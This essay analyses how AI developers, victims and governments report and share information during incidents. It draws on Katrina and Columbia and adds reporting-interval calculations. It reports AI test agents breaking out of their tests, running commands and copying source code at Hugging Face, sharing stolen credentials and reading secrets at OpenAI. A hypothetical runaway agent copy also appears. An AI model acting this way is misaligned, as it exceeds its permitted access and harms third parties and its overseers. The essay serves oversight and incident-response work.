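According to The Vanguard USA, the practices are voluntary and call for notifying the public "as early as feasible". A company can defend almost any date under that standard. But voluntary guidance sometimes carries weight in court, and the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. A developer that told a victim nothing for six weeks might then have to explain why it ignored published advice from three federal agencies.

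The Mitiga executive objects that the practices are written for laboratories, while most of the harmed organisations were not running the agents. One practice has developers revoke the credentials they control. But the victim has to cancel any access an agent has obtained inside its systems, and it can do so only if somebody tells it about that access. The executive advises potential victims to publish a contact address that developers can find, to put notification terms into contracts with agent vendors, and to report an agent's intrusion to CISA and the police as they would any other intrusion.

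### What a one-way notice leaves out

Critics of the third view object that a one-way notice can't produce a shared picture, because nobody has to answer it. Suppose the developer in the overnight example reports to California the following week. The state gets the date and a short description, but doesn't necessarily learn whether the agent is still active or which systems it reached. Neither the software company nor another developer whose agents use the same cloud account learns anything from the report.

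California lets members of the public report incidents, so the software company could write to the same office. Officials must review developers' reports but don't have to review the public's. From 1 January 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary of anonymous, combined figures, which may help legislators but will come too late to help responders.

A government could make more useful the reports it receives by checking them with other developers. When Hugging Face informed law enforcement in July, officials could have asked every large developer that day whether it recognised the network addresses in Hugging Face's logs. Neither company was in a position to do this, since OpenAI didn't know it might be involved, and Hugging Face might have hesitated to send its evidence to possible suspects. Officials would need a contact at each developer who answers within hours, and the victim's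 permission to share its evidence.

Governments would also have to read the reports they receive. In May 2026 a researcher at the security company GitGuardian discovered that passwords and keys for some of CISA's own cloud systems were in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) recounts that nine of his emails went unanswered. The agency learned of the problem on 15 May because a reporter asked about it. CISA later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined", and it has since joined allied agencies in advising companies to keep such reports out of customer support and to acknowledge them within two or three business days. That timing is sensible for a software flaw, but a developer whose agent is out of control in someone else's network would need a reply within the hour.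 CISA deserves credit for publishing the episode. But American developers are supposed to report cyber incidents to CISA, and a legal duty to do so achieves little if the reports don't reach the right staff.

A reply may also persuade companies to report again. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, wants Congress to keep the legal protections for companies that share information. But he thinks companies will share more once they see the government act on what they sent, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025).

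A company and a government may fail to agree on what has happened even when they are in direct contact. During the US suspension of Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from 12 to 30 June 2026, the two sides acted without agreed facts. Notification deadlines are of little use in such a dispute. The suspension lasted 18 days, longer than any of the rules in the table allow for a first report, so a company could have filed everything on time and still been arguing about the facts. The two sides in such a case need one short document that lists the facts both accept, the facts they dispute, and the test or record that would settle each dispute. An outside evaluator could run the tests. The document wouldn't resolve disagreements about how much risk is acceptable, but it would show whether the two sides were disagreeing about that or about the facts.

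### Standing arrangements for exchange

Organisations can exchange information much faster if they have settled the terms before an incident. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for voluntary collaboration on AI security incidents and vulnerabilities. It sets out what companies can share with CISA and its industry partners and what CISA may do with that information, so companies don't have to negotiate those points during an attack. The playbook is limited by what it treats as an incident. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) pairs its working definition with cases in which the AI system is the victim or target, but in July an AI system was the attacker. Hugging Face could have used the playbook as an ordinary victim, but it is less clear that OpenAI would have thought to use it when its own test went wrong.

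The Frontier Model Forum runs an exchange in which its members share vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and signs that a model has acquired dangerous capabilities. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it warns governments against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. This separation helps engineers speak freely, because they are talking to peers at other companies rather than to a regulator. It also means a warning can circulate among developers without reaching a government or a victim. Hugging Face was not a member of the Forum, and a warning that a developer's agent may have entered someone else's network doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

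The proposed AI threat fusion centre is another option. In American usage, a fusion centre is an office where analysts from several agencies combine the information each has received. This suits AI incidents because the evidence is so often split between two places. An analyst with both Hugging Face's list of addresses and a developer's list of its own servers could have found the match in minutes. But developers would have to hand over an inventory of their systems in advance, and a combined inventory would be an attractive target for spies. It would be safer to leave the lists with the companies and send each company the same query.

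MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST has more modest plans. It will form a community of interest on AI incident management, where organisations can exchange lessons, and study what information sharing and reporting AI incidents require. The community would help people get to know their counterparts at other companies, which could be as useful as a formal channel during a response.

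### What keeps companies from sharing

Fear of liability is the first obstacle to frank reporting, since a candid account of an incident may help whoever sues over it. The EU Code tries to reduce this fear by recognising that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, says it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice, and compares it to the EU's data breach rules, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. Lawmakers could go further and bar courts from treating an incident report itself as evidence of fault. Victims could still use the logs to prove their case, so the rule would protect developers who report early while keeping them responsible for the harm.

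Legal privilege can also complicate sharing. It protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and a company that shows them to an outsider may lose the protection. The key practices do not address privilege. National Law Review advises companies to structure their investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which is good advice for a defendant but may keep the most informative document from other responders. To avoid this, engineers can record times, accounts and actions in a factual timeline that they expect to share, while lawyers assess what those facts mean for the company in a separate document.

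Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and an agent's transcript may expose the design of a test or the instructions that make a model perform well. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on. These rules make it safer to file a report, but the report may take longer to reach people who could use it. A developer can release the part of a transcript that shows what the agent did on the victim's machines and withhold the rest. If the victim suspects something important is missing, an independent investigator could read the whole record under a confidentiality agreement, much as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI.

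Companies worry about competition law because regulators are suspicious of rivals who exchange information in private. Two developers discussing why a model failed could easily end up discussing when its replacement will go on sale. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats and defences. A written list of permitted subjects, agreed with competition lawyers beforehand, would help engineers stay within the exemption. It suits network addresses and attack methods better than information about why an agent tried to leave its test, so Congress may need to extend it to cover loss-of-control incidents.

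Classification can prevent governments from sharing what they know with developers. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign group is exploiting the same weakness as a runaway agent, yet be unable to tell the engineers who could fix it. Agencies can write a short unclassified version of a warning that lists the addresses to block but omits the source. It also helps if a few people at each developer hold security clearances before an incident, because vetting takes far longer than most responses.

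### What Washington had settled by December 2026

The 2015 Act is the main US law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats with one another or with the government. It also protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). The latest extension, part of a temporary funding bill passed in September, expires on 11 December 2026.

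The House of Representatives has passed a defence policy bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that section 1706 of the bill would also add a definition of AI and require the government to maintain the ability to share threat information in real time. Thirty-five business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November in support. The Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill, after a vote to do so failed in July.

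The renewal was still not law in early December. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a large package that would keep the government funded and might include the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Negotiators had yet to release the text and were arguing over money for the war with Iran, an issue unrelated to information sharing. If the Act lapses, companies can still tell each other about an attack, but their lawyers will have more to check first.

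President Trump's AI task force has moved slowly on reporting by developers. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force agreed at its first meeting, in October, to develop ways for AI laboratories to give the government early warnings and notify it of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to defeat a model's safeguards). It did not discuss new laws. On 12 November its vice-chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fearing legal consequences.

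That meeting produced no decisions, and two days later the administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax' Before His Task Force Confronted Rogue*. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) reports that the government's statement left open whether any new legal protection would replace the 2015 Act or extend it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, so its report is due in mid-February 2027. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

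A federal standard could also change what the states receive. California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance document in place of the state's requirements, if the federal version is substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal version doesn't have to include any report to California. Developers would then have one set of forms to complete, which would help during an incident, but California would depend on the federal government to pass the information on.

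## Why reports become rituals and how to recognise it

Ritual reporting is reporting that continues on schedule although no decision depends on it. A developer could meet every legal deadline for reporting an incident without the reports changing anyone's decisions. The same can happen inside a company, when a summary goes out every two hours to thirty people who file it, or when nobody opens the live record.

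Supporters of the three views disagree about how much this matters. Supporters of fixed cycles think a regular report is worth sending even when there is little news, because people come to rely on it. Supporters of live records suspect that many scheduled reports exist mainly to show managers that somebody is working on the problem. Supporters of legal deadlines want notices partly for oversight, so a notice can be worth having even if nobody acts on it right away. A status report that helps nobody make a decision during the incident is harder to justify, because the people who write it have little time to spare.

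### How reporting loses its purpose

Organisations often adopt a procedure because others expect it of them. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations gain legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival by adopting the formal structures their society regards as proper, whether or not these improve the work. If the structures get in the way, the organisation keeps the official procedure going alongside what people actually do. An AI developer might adopt FEMA's status form because customers and regulators recognise it, while its engineers run the response from a chat channel and somebody fills in the form afterwards.

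Meyer and Rowan also left later researchers the question of how far controlling organisations leads them to conform as a ritual, according to *Institutionalized Rules and Formal Structures* from the podcast Talking About Organizations. This is a serious concern for anyone who favours legal deadlines, because a company that faces a penalty for a missing report, but none for a useless one, will make sure it produces a report whether or not it is useful.

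People also write reassuring documents when they don't know what to do. Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), studied plans for disasters that planners had little or no experience of, such as a nuclear war, a reactor meltdown or a gigantic oil spill. He called these plans "fantasy documents" because they had no chance of working but served as symbols of control. Guillén's (2001) review of the book describes organisations making unrealistic plans to reassure the groups they answer to. A developer's promise to shut down every copy of a model within an hour would belong in this category if its staff had never tried to find every copy. A status report can give the same false confidence when its author measures progress against the plan ("step four of seven complete") rather than against the state of the incident.

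Reports written after an emergency can also become rituals. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that officials often produce "lessons learned" reports to prove that someone in authority has done something, and that it is hard to test whether anyone has learned anything.

People take warnings less seriously when no disaster follows them. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, NASA engineers had repeatedly found problems with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how they found the cause each time and fixed it, for instance by adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. When engineers warned about the cold weather before the last launch,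 they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that the launch was a terrible mistake but involved no misconduct. That makes the case more worrying, because honest engineers can file accurate reports of a fault for years, with each report making the next one less alarming. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI before July 2026, since staff were used to agents taking unintended shortcuts.

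Bad news also tends to soften as it moves up an organisation. Each person who passes on a report has to shorten it, and the qualifications are the easiest part to cut. A manager who doubts a frightening claim will ask for confirmation first, which few managers do with good news. These explanations are plausible but have not been measured. Two American inquiries, however, show in detail how a warning can weaken before it reaches the people in charge.

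### The levee breach in New Orleans

Hurricane Katrina came ashore early on Monday 29 August 2005. The Homeland Security Operations Center in Washington was responsible for telling the Department of Homeland Security and the White House what was happening. It issued situation reports at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m., and shorter "Spot Reports" in between.

*Lack of Situational Awareness*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on the hurricane, explains that FEMA had to send its contribution three hours before each main report, and that FEMA's own staff had to submit their material two hours before that. FEMA's information was therefore at least five hours old when the centre sent it out.

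FEMA's only employee in New Orleans was Marty Bahamonde, a public affairs officer who was there to prepare for a visit by the agency's director, Michael Brown. The table compares what Bahamonde and others reported with what the centre told its readers. It draws on the Senate chapter, on Bahamonde's testimony and on a log of White House documents in *A Failure of Initiative*, the House committee's report. All times are Central, an hour behind Washington.

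| Time | What people reported from the area | What the operations centre sent out |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14–8:25 a.m. | The National Weather Service reports a breach on the Industrial Canal | Spot Report: water is coming over the levees in the Ninth Ward |
| 10:22 a.m. | | Spot Report: water is rising in the Ninth Ward, and nobody knows whether a levee has broken |
| About 11 a.m. | Bahamonde hears that the 17th Street Canal levee has broken and telephones FEMA | |
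| 12:51–1:20 p.m. | The Coast Guard tells the centre that a levee has broken | A report reaches the White House: no levee failures |
| 4–5 p.m. | The Weather Service describes two breaches, and Bahamonde boards a helicopter | Situation report: early reports indicate no breach, assessment pending |
| 6:35 p.m. | | Spot Report: a small breach at the 17th Street Canal |
| About 7 p.m. | Bahamonde lands and telephones Brown: about 80 per cent of the city is under water | |
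| 9:30 p.m. | | Spot Report with Bahamonde's account: a breach a quarter of a mile long |
| 11:02 p.m. | | The White House receives that Spot Report |
| 5:33 a.m. Tuesday | | The White House receives a situation report confirming the breaches |

The Senate committee found no message from the centre between 10:22 and 5 p.m., but the House log includes the one that reached the White House at 1:20 p.m.

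The 5 p.m. report was wrong when the centre issued it. The centre wrote that "preliminary reports indicate the levees in New Orleans have not been breached", but most had indicated the opposite. Senate investigators found only one supporting statement, from Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco. When a White House official asked about the levees in a videoconference that morning, she said she thought they had held but that this could change. Nobody from New Orleans seems to have been on the call to correct her. The 5 p.m. report was the last that Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, received that day, and he went to bed believing that the levees had held.

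By then Bahamonde had seen the breach himself. After landing he made three phone calls. In the last, he asked FEMA's public affairs staff to arrange a conference call so that he could tell as many people as possible. About five minutes later they called back to ask how sure he was, because there was "some pushback" on the need for a conference call. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2006) that he had never been so sure of anything in his life. The conference call took place at about 9 p.m., according to a *New York Times* chronology that Senator Mark Dayton read at a later U.S. Senate hearing.

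Brown thanked Bahamonde and said he would call the White House. He did not call Chertoff, and later testified that doing so would have wasted his time. Brown says he told senior White House staff about the breach on Monday, but the White House would not confirm this to the House committee.

Bahamonde's account reached the White House in writing four hours after he landed, but officials there didn't consider the breach confirmed for another six and a half hours. Ken Rapuano, the deputy homeland security adviser, told House investigators that "this was just Marty's observation" and that it is difficult to tell a broken levee from one that water is flowing over. But *Government Response*, another chapter of the Senate report, describes White House staff sending their own report of a broken levee to Rapuano and others at 10:13 on Monday morning.

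Chertoff gave senators a different explanation, recorded in PBS's *Chertoff Grilled About U.S. Katrina Response*. He said that some messages never reached the operations centre, others conflicted, and the effort to establish the truth fell short. The Senate committee accepted only part of this. It found that the reports disagreed about how bad the catastrophe was, but not about whether there was one.

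### Why accurate reports counted for less

The 9:30 Spot Report described hundreds of people on roofs and balconies, and bodies floating in the water. The wording of the bad news had hardly softened, but readers gave it less weight because of who had supplied it and what kind of document it was. Officials testified that they regarded situation reports as more authoritative than Spot Reports, and almost all of them said they learned of the flooding only after Tuesday's 5 a.m. report. Chertoff did not use email, and nobody at the centre made sure he got the news another way.

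Some officials described Monday's reports of flooding as "normal, typical hurricane background stuff", which is close to what Vaughan found at NASA. The centre's director, Matthew Broderick, took comfort from media coverage of people drinking beer in the streets, even though his staff were reluctant to rely on alarming media reports.

People relied on the 5 p.m. report, so it was not a pure ritual. The centre appears to have assembled it from old material to meet a deadline, but readers took it for the department's considered view. This probably did more harm than a report nobody read, because an official who received nothing at 5 p.m. might have telephoned someone.

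Rapuano said that confirmation of a breach "would not have changed anything we would have done", because search and rescue was already under way. If he was right, even a perfect report would have made no difference. The House committee disagreed because water coming through a breach keeps flowing until the city floods to the level of the lake, whereas water flowing over a levee stops when the storm surge falls. A breach meant many more people would have to leave, and the committee thought that confirming it sooner could have brought forward the evacuation.

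The evidence only partly supports the committee. FEMA asked the Department of Transportation for buses at 1:47 a.m. on Wednesday, about 20 hours after the White House received confirmation. Something besides missing information was delaying the evacuation, and Brown blamed a logistics system he already knew was broken.

More reporting did not solve the problem either. Louisiana's situation report grew from nine pages on Sunday to 75 by Wednesday evening, and the state's operations manager said the volume of incoming information had overwhelmed his staff. Meanwhile, thousands of people were gathering at the city's Convention Center with little food or water. The Washington centre did not mention them in its reports until Friday morning, partly because its staff had confused the building with the Superdome. Chertoff heard about them from a radio reporter on Thursday and at first suggested the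 story was a rumour.

### The foam strike on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. A piece of foam insulation up to 27 inches long broke off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds later and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour (NASA, 2011). On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing. Columbia broke apart and its seven astronauts died.

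Foam strikes were familiar by then. The tank's designers were supposed to ensure it shed no debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981. NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles after that flight. During the Challenger inquiry, the shuttle programme's manager cited concerns about foam as an example of how well the programme handled risk.

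While Columbia was in orbit, NASA engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing, but none produced any. Investigators counted at least eight further "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to the board's account, which Spaceflight Now published. Without pictures, the engineers had to estimate the damage using a computer model called Crater, which predicted how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.

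NASA managers maintained throughout that there were "no safety-of-flight issues", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. One slide from the engineers' briefing, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", helps explain why. "Conservatism" meant that Crater had predicted deeper damage than the tests produced, so a manager who read only the title would have taken it as good news. The engineers noted in small type at the bottom of the slide that the piece of foam was about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 for the piece in the tests.

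The foam that hit Columbia was 640 times larger than the foam in the tests behind the slide's reassuring title, so those tests provided very little evidence about the damage. The engineers had used "significant" and "significantly" five times on the slide, with meanings ranging from a small error in the model to damage that could destroy the shuttle. The title also covered only tiles, but the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the wing's front edge.

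Managers got an even simpler version. The Washington Times (2003) quoted NASA's in-flight conclusion that there might be some local structural damage "but no burn-through and no safety of flight issue". This version left out the comparison of volumes and stated the conclusion more firmly, though nobody had learned anything more about the wing.

The board also found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. They couldn't do so without pictures. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for alerts reverses that burden of proof.

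After the accident Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme's manager, said the crew could not have repaired the wing anyway. Like Rapuano, he was arguing that better information would have made no difference. NASA later studied the question for the board and concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the crew, though at some risk, if managers had recognised the damage early enough. Officials who believe nothing can be done have little reason to ask for better information, so they may never learn that they had a choice.

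### When routine earns its place

The first benefit of a regular report is that it shows the channel works, so a missing one is a warning. As Katrina approached, the Louisiana National Guard told its teams to report to their command post every two hours. Officials in Washington had no such check on their own people. The operations centre's two most senior officials didn't know that the department had advisers in New Orleans and Baton Rouge who were sending in reports. If they had expected a message from each adviser at set times, they would at least have known whom to ask.

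This benefit depends on someone being responsible for noticing and following up missing reports, and on bad news going through the same channel as routine news. A daily email from a developer to a cloud company does little to show that they can reach each other in an emergency if the developer would then phone a number nobody has tried for a year.

People also know when to look for a regular report, and over time they learn to trust what they read. Katrina supports this argument, because officials who had overlooked three alarming Spot Reports noticed the next scheduled report. It is also evidence against the assumption that people will use information once it is available. The Spot Reports were the closest thing the government had to a live record, but most of their intended readers didn't read them that night.

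But trust in the schedule also meant an error made at 5 p.m. could last twelve hours. Routine reports are safe only if readers give a correction as much weight as the report it replaces. The centre could have sent its evening update under the heading "Replaces the 5 p.m. situation report" and kept phoning the key people until they answered.

Finally, a regular report leaves a record for an inquiry. Congress could establish almost to the minute when the White House learned about the levees because officials had kept the reports and emails. The evidence was weaker where people had only spoken, and the Senate committee could not establish when Governor Blanco discovered her mistake. A record is most useful if it was written for the people running the response. People who write mainly for a future inquiry will be tempted to leave out their doubts, which are often what the inquiry needs.

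These benefits have to justify the time the reports take. Brown testified that, during the response, Chertoff once asked him for a morning briefing. Brown's staff spent the night preparing it, then waited about two hours for Chertoff to finish other business, until Brown sent them back to work. Brown was defending his own record, but his story will be plausible to many people who have worked in a large organisation.

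### Five tests

Five questions can help a response team tell a useful status report from a ritual one:

1. Does the report name a decision, the person who must make it and the time by which they must make it?
2. Can the reader see what has changed since the last report?
3. Can the reader see what is still unknown, and what would follow if the answer turned out to be bad?
4. Can the reader question someone who has seen the evidence?
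5. Would anyone act differently without the report?

Mentioning an uncertainty is not enough to satisfy the third question, because both of the misleading documents did that. The operations centre wrote that an assessment of the levees was still pending, and NASA's engineers put the size of the foam on their slide. Both documents gave a reassuring statement first and left the reader to work out what the uncertainty meant. The centre could have written, "We do not know whether the levees have broken. If they have, the city will go on filling overnight and tens of thousands of people will need to leave." Chertoff might still have gone to bed, but he would have known that he was putting off a decision about evacuation.

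The fourth question is also stricter than it looks. The White House official who asked about the levees on Monday morning was right to ask, but he got his answer from someone who didn't know. A report should therefore name someone who has seen the evidence, even if that person is fairly junior.

To answer the fifth question, a team can ask each reader, after an exercise or a real incident, what they did because of a particular report. If nobody did anything, the team can send it to fewer people, combine it with another or stop it. A report of no change, such as "All 40 copies still stopped, checked at 07:25", is still useful if it lets a tired commander sleep for another two hours. Some readers will say that a report changed nothing because they thought they had no options, as Rapuano and Dittemore did. The team should find out whether they were right before cancelling the report.

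These questions come from investigations of two disasters, so some reports may fail them and still work well among people who know each other. A failed test is a good reason to ask the readers what they need, but it doesn't prove that the report is worthless.

### Two reports on the same incident

Suppose the overnight agent test has reached 07:30. The developer also runs customer-service agents on the same model, and these start work at 09:00. The response team could send its chief operating officer this update:

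> **Incident update 4, 07:30.** The response team continues to make good progress. We have contained the agents and have seen no significant impact on our systems. We are in contact with the third party and are following the incident response plan. Analysis of the logs continues. The next update will be at 09:30.

Or it could send this one:

> **Incident update 4, 07:30**
>
> **Decision for the chief operating officer by 08:30:** whether to start the customer-service agents at 09:00. They use the same model as the test agents. The incident commander recommends keeping them off until noon, which would make about 3,000 customers wait longer for an answer.
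>
> **Changed since 05:30:** 39 of the 40 test agents have stopped, up from 38. The software company answered our call at 06:50 and has taken its server offline.
>
> **Not known:** whether copy 27 is still running. Its last log entry is from 03:52, and its machine does not respond. If it is running, it could contact other companies. We also don't know why the first copy contacted the server, so the customer-service agents might do the same.
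>
> **Questions:** The duty analyst has the logs open and is available on extension 4410. The next update will be at 09:30, or immediately if we find copy 27.

The first update contains no request for the chief operating officer. She may not know that the customer-service agents use the same model, so she has no reason to connect the incident with the 09:00 start. From the second, she learns what she has to decide, how long she has and what the downsides of caution would be, so she can't overlook the decision even if she rejects the commander's recommendation.

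"Good progress" could describe any two hours of any incident. The second update gives two changes she can compare with the previous report. If the count of stopped agents is still 39 at 09:30, she will know the search for the last copy has stalled.

Someone who reads "contained" would not learn about copy 27. Whoever wrote the first update may have meant only that the team had cut off the agents it could find. "No significant impact on our systems" may also be true, because the harm was to someone else's systems. The second author states both unknowns and connects each to a possible consequence. One of them bears directly on the decision, because nobody can say the customer-service agents are safe to start without knowing why the first agent misbehaved.

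A reader who wanted to know more after the first update would have to reply to a group address, and might not get an answer. The second update gives the analyst's extension, so the reader can call directly. The analyst may not welcome the interruption, but a two-minute call before 08:30 would take less of her time than a second incident.

The customer-service agents will start at 09:00 with or without the first update. The second update gives the chief operating officer a reason to stop them. Even if she reads it and starts them anyway, it passes the test, because she will have made a decision she otherwise wouldn't have known to make.

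The first update is easier to write and safer for its author, because nobody will ask an awkward question about "good progress". The author of the second has admitted to losing track of an agent. If the chief operating officer demands to know who lost it, the 09:30 update will probably read much more like the first.

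## How often to report and how much certainty to wait for

The chief operating officer read the 07:30 update and expects the next one at 09:30, but the two-hour interval was a guess. Writing to her every ten minutes would leave the team little time to look for copy 27. If the team wrote only once a day, she would have to decide about the 09:00 start using yesterday's facts. The team must also decide how sure to be before telling her something, because the information gets older while someone checks it.

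### The age of a report

Engineers who design sensor networks have studied mathematically how often to send updates. A sensor that transmits too rarely leaves people with old readings, while one that transmits too often can clog the network and make new readings wait behind stale ones. Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser showed in *Real-time status: How often should one update?* (2012) that a rate in between keeps readings freshest. *The Age of Information* (2016), by two of the same researchers, defines the age of a status update as the current time minus the timestamp of the newest update received. *The Age of Information in Networks* (2018) also builds on the 2012 paper.

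The age of information is the time since the facts in the latest report received were known to be true. If the analyst counts the stopped agents at 05:10 and the executive gets the count at 05:30, it is already twenty minutes old. By the time the 07:30 update replaces it, the count is two hours and twenty minutes old.

If a team reports every T hours and takes d hours to prepare and deliver each report, the information in the latest report is d hours old when it arrives and d + T hours old just before the next one arrives. Its age rises steadily in between, so the average is d + T/2 hours.

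During Hurricane Katrina, Washington's main reports came out every twelve hours, and FEMA's information was delayed by at least five hours. Readers therefore had FEMA information that was at least 11 hours old on average and at least 17 hours old at worst. Reporting every two hours with the same delay would have cut the average to 6 hours, as would removing the delay and keeping the twelve-hour interval.

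Fresher reports take more staff time. Suppose each report costs c person-hours to write. Suppose too that each hour of average age costs k person-hours for every hour the incident lasts, because people repeat work or pursue tasks that no longer matter. The total cost per hour is then:

k(d + T/2) + c/T

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its slope, k/2 − c/T², is zero, which gives T = √(2c/k). If a report takes four people an hour (c = 4) and k is 0.5, then T = √16, or 4 hours. The table shows these figures for several intervals when preparation takes an hour.

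| Interval (hours) | Average age (hours) | Cost of age | Cost of writing | Total (person-hours per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 24 | 13 | 6.5 | 0.17 | 6.67 |

These numbers are an illustration, since nobody has measured k for an AI incident, but the general pattern is useful. Reporting at half or twice the best interval adds only 20 per cent here to the combined burden of writing reports and working from old information, so a team needn't argue for long about whether to report every three hours or every five. Because of the square root, reporting twice as often makes sense only if old information does four times as much harm, or if a report takes a quarter of the effort. The delay d doesn't affect the best interval, but cutting an hour from it makes every report an hour fresher.

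The model treats every hour of a report's age as equally harmful. *Age and Value of Information* (2017) drops this assumption by letting the harm grow unevenly with age. In the overnight test, an hour-old report would have done little harm at 02:30 but a lot at 03:55, just before the next batch of agents was due to start. The model also doesn't account for old reports that are still correct. Researchers have therefore proposed an "age of incorrect information", which grows only while the reader's picture is wrong. It is one of the measures cited in *Towards a Sustainable Age of Information Metric* (2026).

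The value of k also depends on whose losses the team counts. A developer that counts only its own staff's wasted time might set k at 0.5 and report every four hours. If it also counted the losses of a company whose systems its agents had entered, k might be 8, and the same formula would give one hour.

### Two intervals and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's published timeline of the July attack allows a rough test of two intervals. The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July (all times UTC). They ran their first commands there at 16:07 that day and copied source code at 00:50 on Monday 13 July, about 44 hours after they first obtained data.

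A daily reporting cycle starting at 08:00 on 11 July would have produced two reports before the copying, and a four-hourly cycle eleven, the last one 50 minutes before the copying. If Hugging Face had known about the first commands at once, readers on the daily cycle would have waited almost sixteen hours to hear of them. Readers on the four-hourly cycle would have heard at 20:00, because the 16:00 report would have gone out seven minutes before the commands.

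But Hugging Face did not discover the intrusion until 13 July, so over the weekend it would have written either two or eleven reports that nothing was wrong. No reporting interval helps until somebody detects the incident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had improved its alerts so a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, though it didn't say how long the July signals had waited. An alert that reached someone at 16:30 that Saturday would have left more than 32 hours to protect the source code.

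Some events move faster than any sensible reporting schedule, even after detection. The agents shared stolen Hugging Face credentials with one another 26 minutes after the first disclosure. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert at 12:03, agents began reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in the company's own systems at about 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would have required a pause by 12:33 unless staff could show that the alert was false. They did not yet know which test had caused the alert, so they might have had to pause more than one.

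### Why a response needs both schedules and triggers

An escalation trigger is an event, agreed in advance, that requires an immediate report to a named person. Urgent news then reaches that person after only the preparation time d, however long the interval between scheduled reports. But silence between triggers may mean that nothing has changed or that the channel has failed, and a regular report helps show which.

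Silence is reassuring only if a warning would probably have got through. Suppose the cloud company thinks there is an even chance of further trouble overnight, and a one-in-five chance that a warning from the developer would fail to reach it. After a silent night, there is still a one-in-six chance that there was trouble. The company would learn much more from a routine message at 06:00 that read "All known agents still stopped, checked 05:50".

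The US agencies' key practices apply similar reasoning to machines by treating a silent monitor as a reason to shut agents down. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also suggest planting "canaries", which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits. Contact with a decoy is a good trigger because nobody has to judge whether the agent meant harm.

Most triggers need someone to recognise the event, which is difficult when agents behave in new ways. To address this, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write down the claims on which a model's safety depends before releasing it. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify the government. Apollo Research (2025), which made the proposal, warns that too narrow a definition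 of an incident misses threats and too broad a definition creates needless work. A complicated definition also gives an attacker more time while staff decide whether it applies.

A developer could use the same method for a single test. Before the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI might have written, "The agents cannot exchange messages." The on-call staff who found the message board on 27 June would then have had to report it without first deciding whether it was dangerous. The list of claims should be short, because some will fail harmlessly and still take up somebody's time. It should also cover more than computer networks. National Law Review notes that the agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and misuse of physical machinery.

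### How sure to be before acting

A mistaken early report may lead a company to take a working server offline or a customer to blame the wrong developer. People who have responded to several false alarms may also be slower to respond to the next alarm. But if the team waits for proof before reporting, the harm from the incident may continue.

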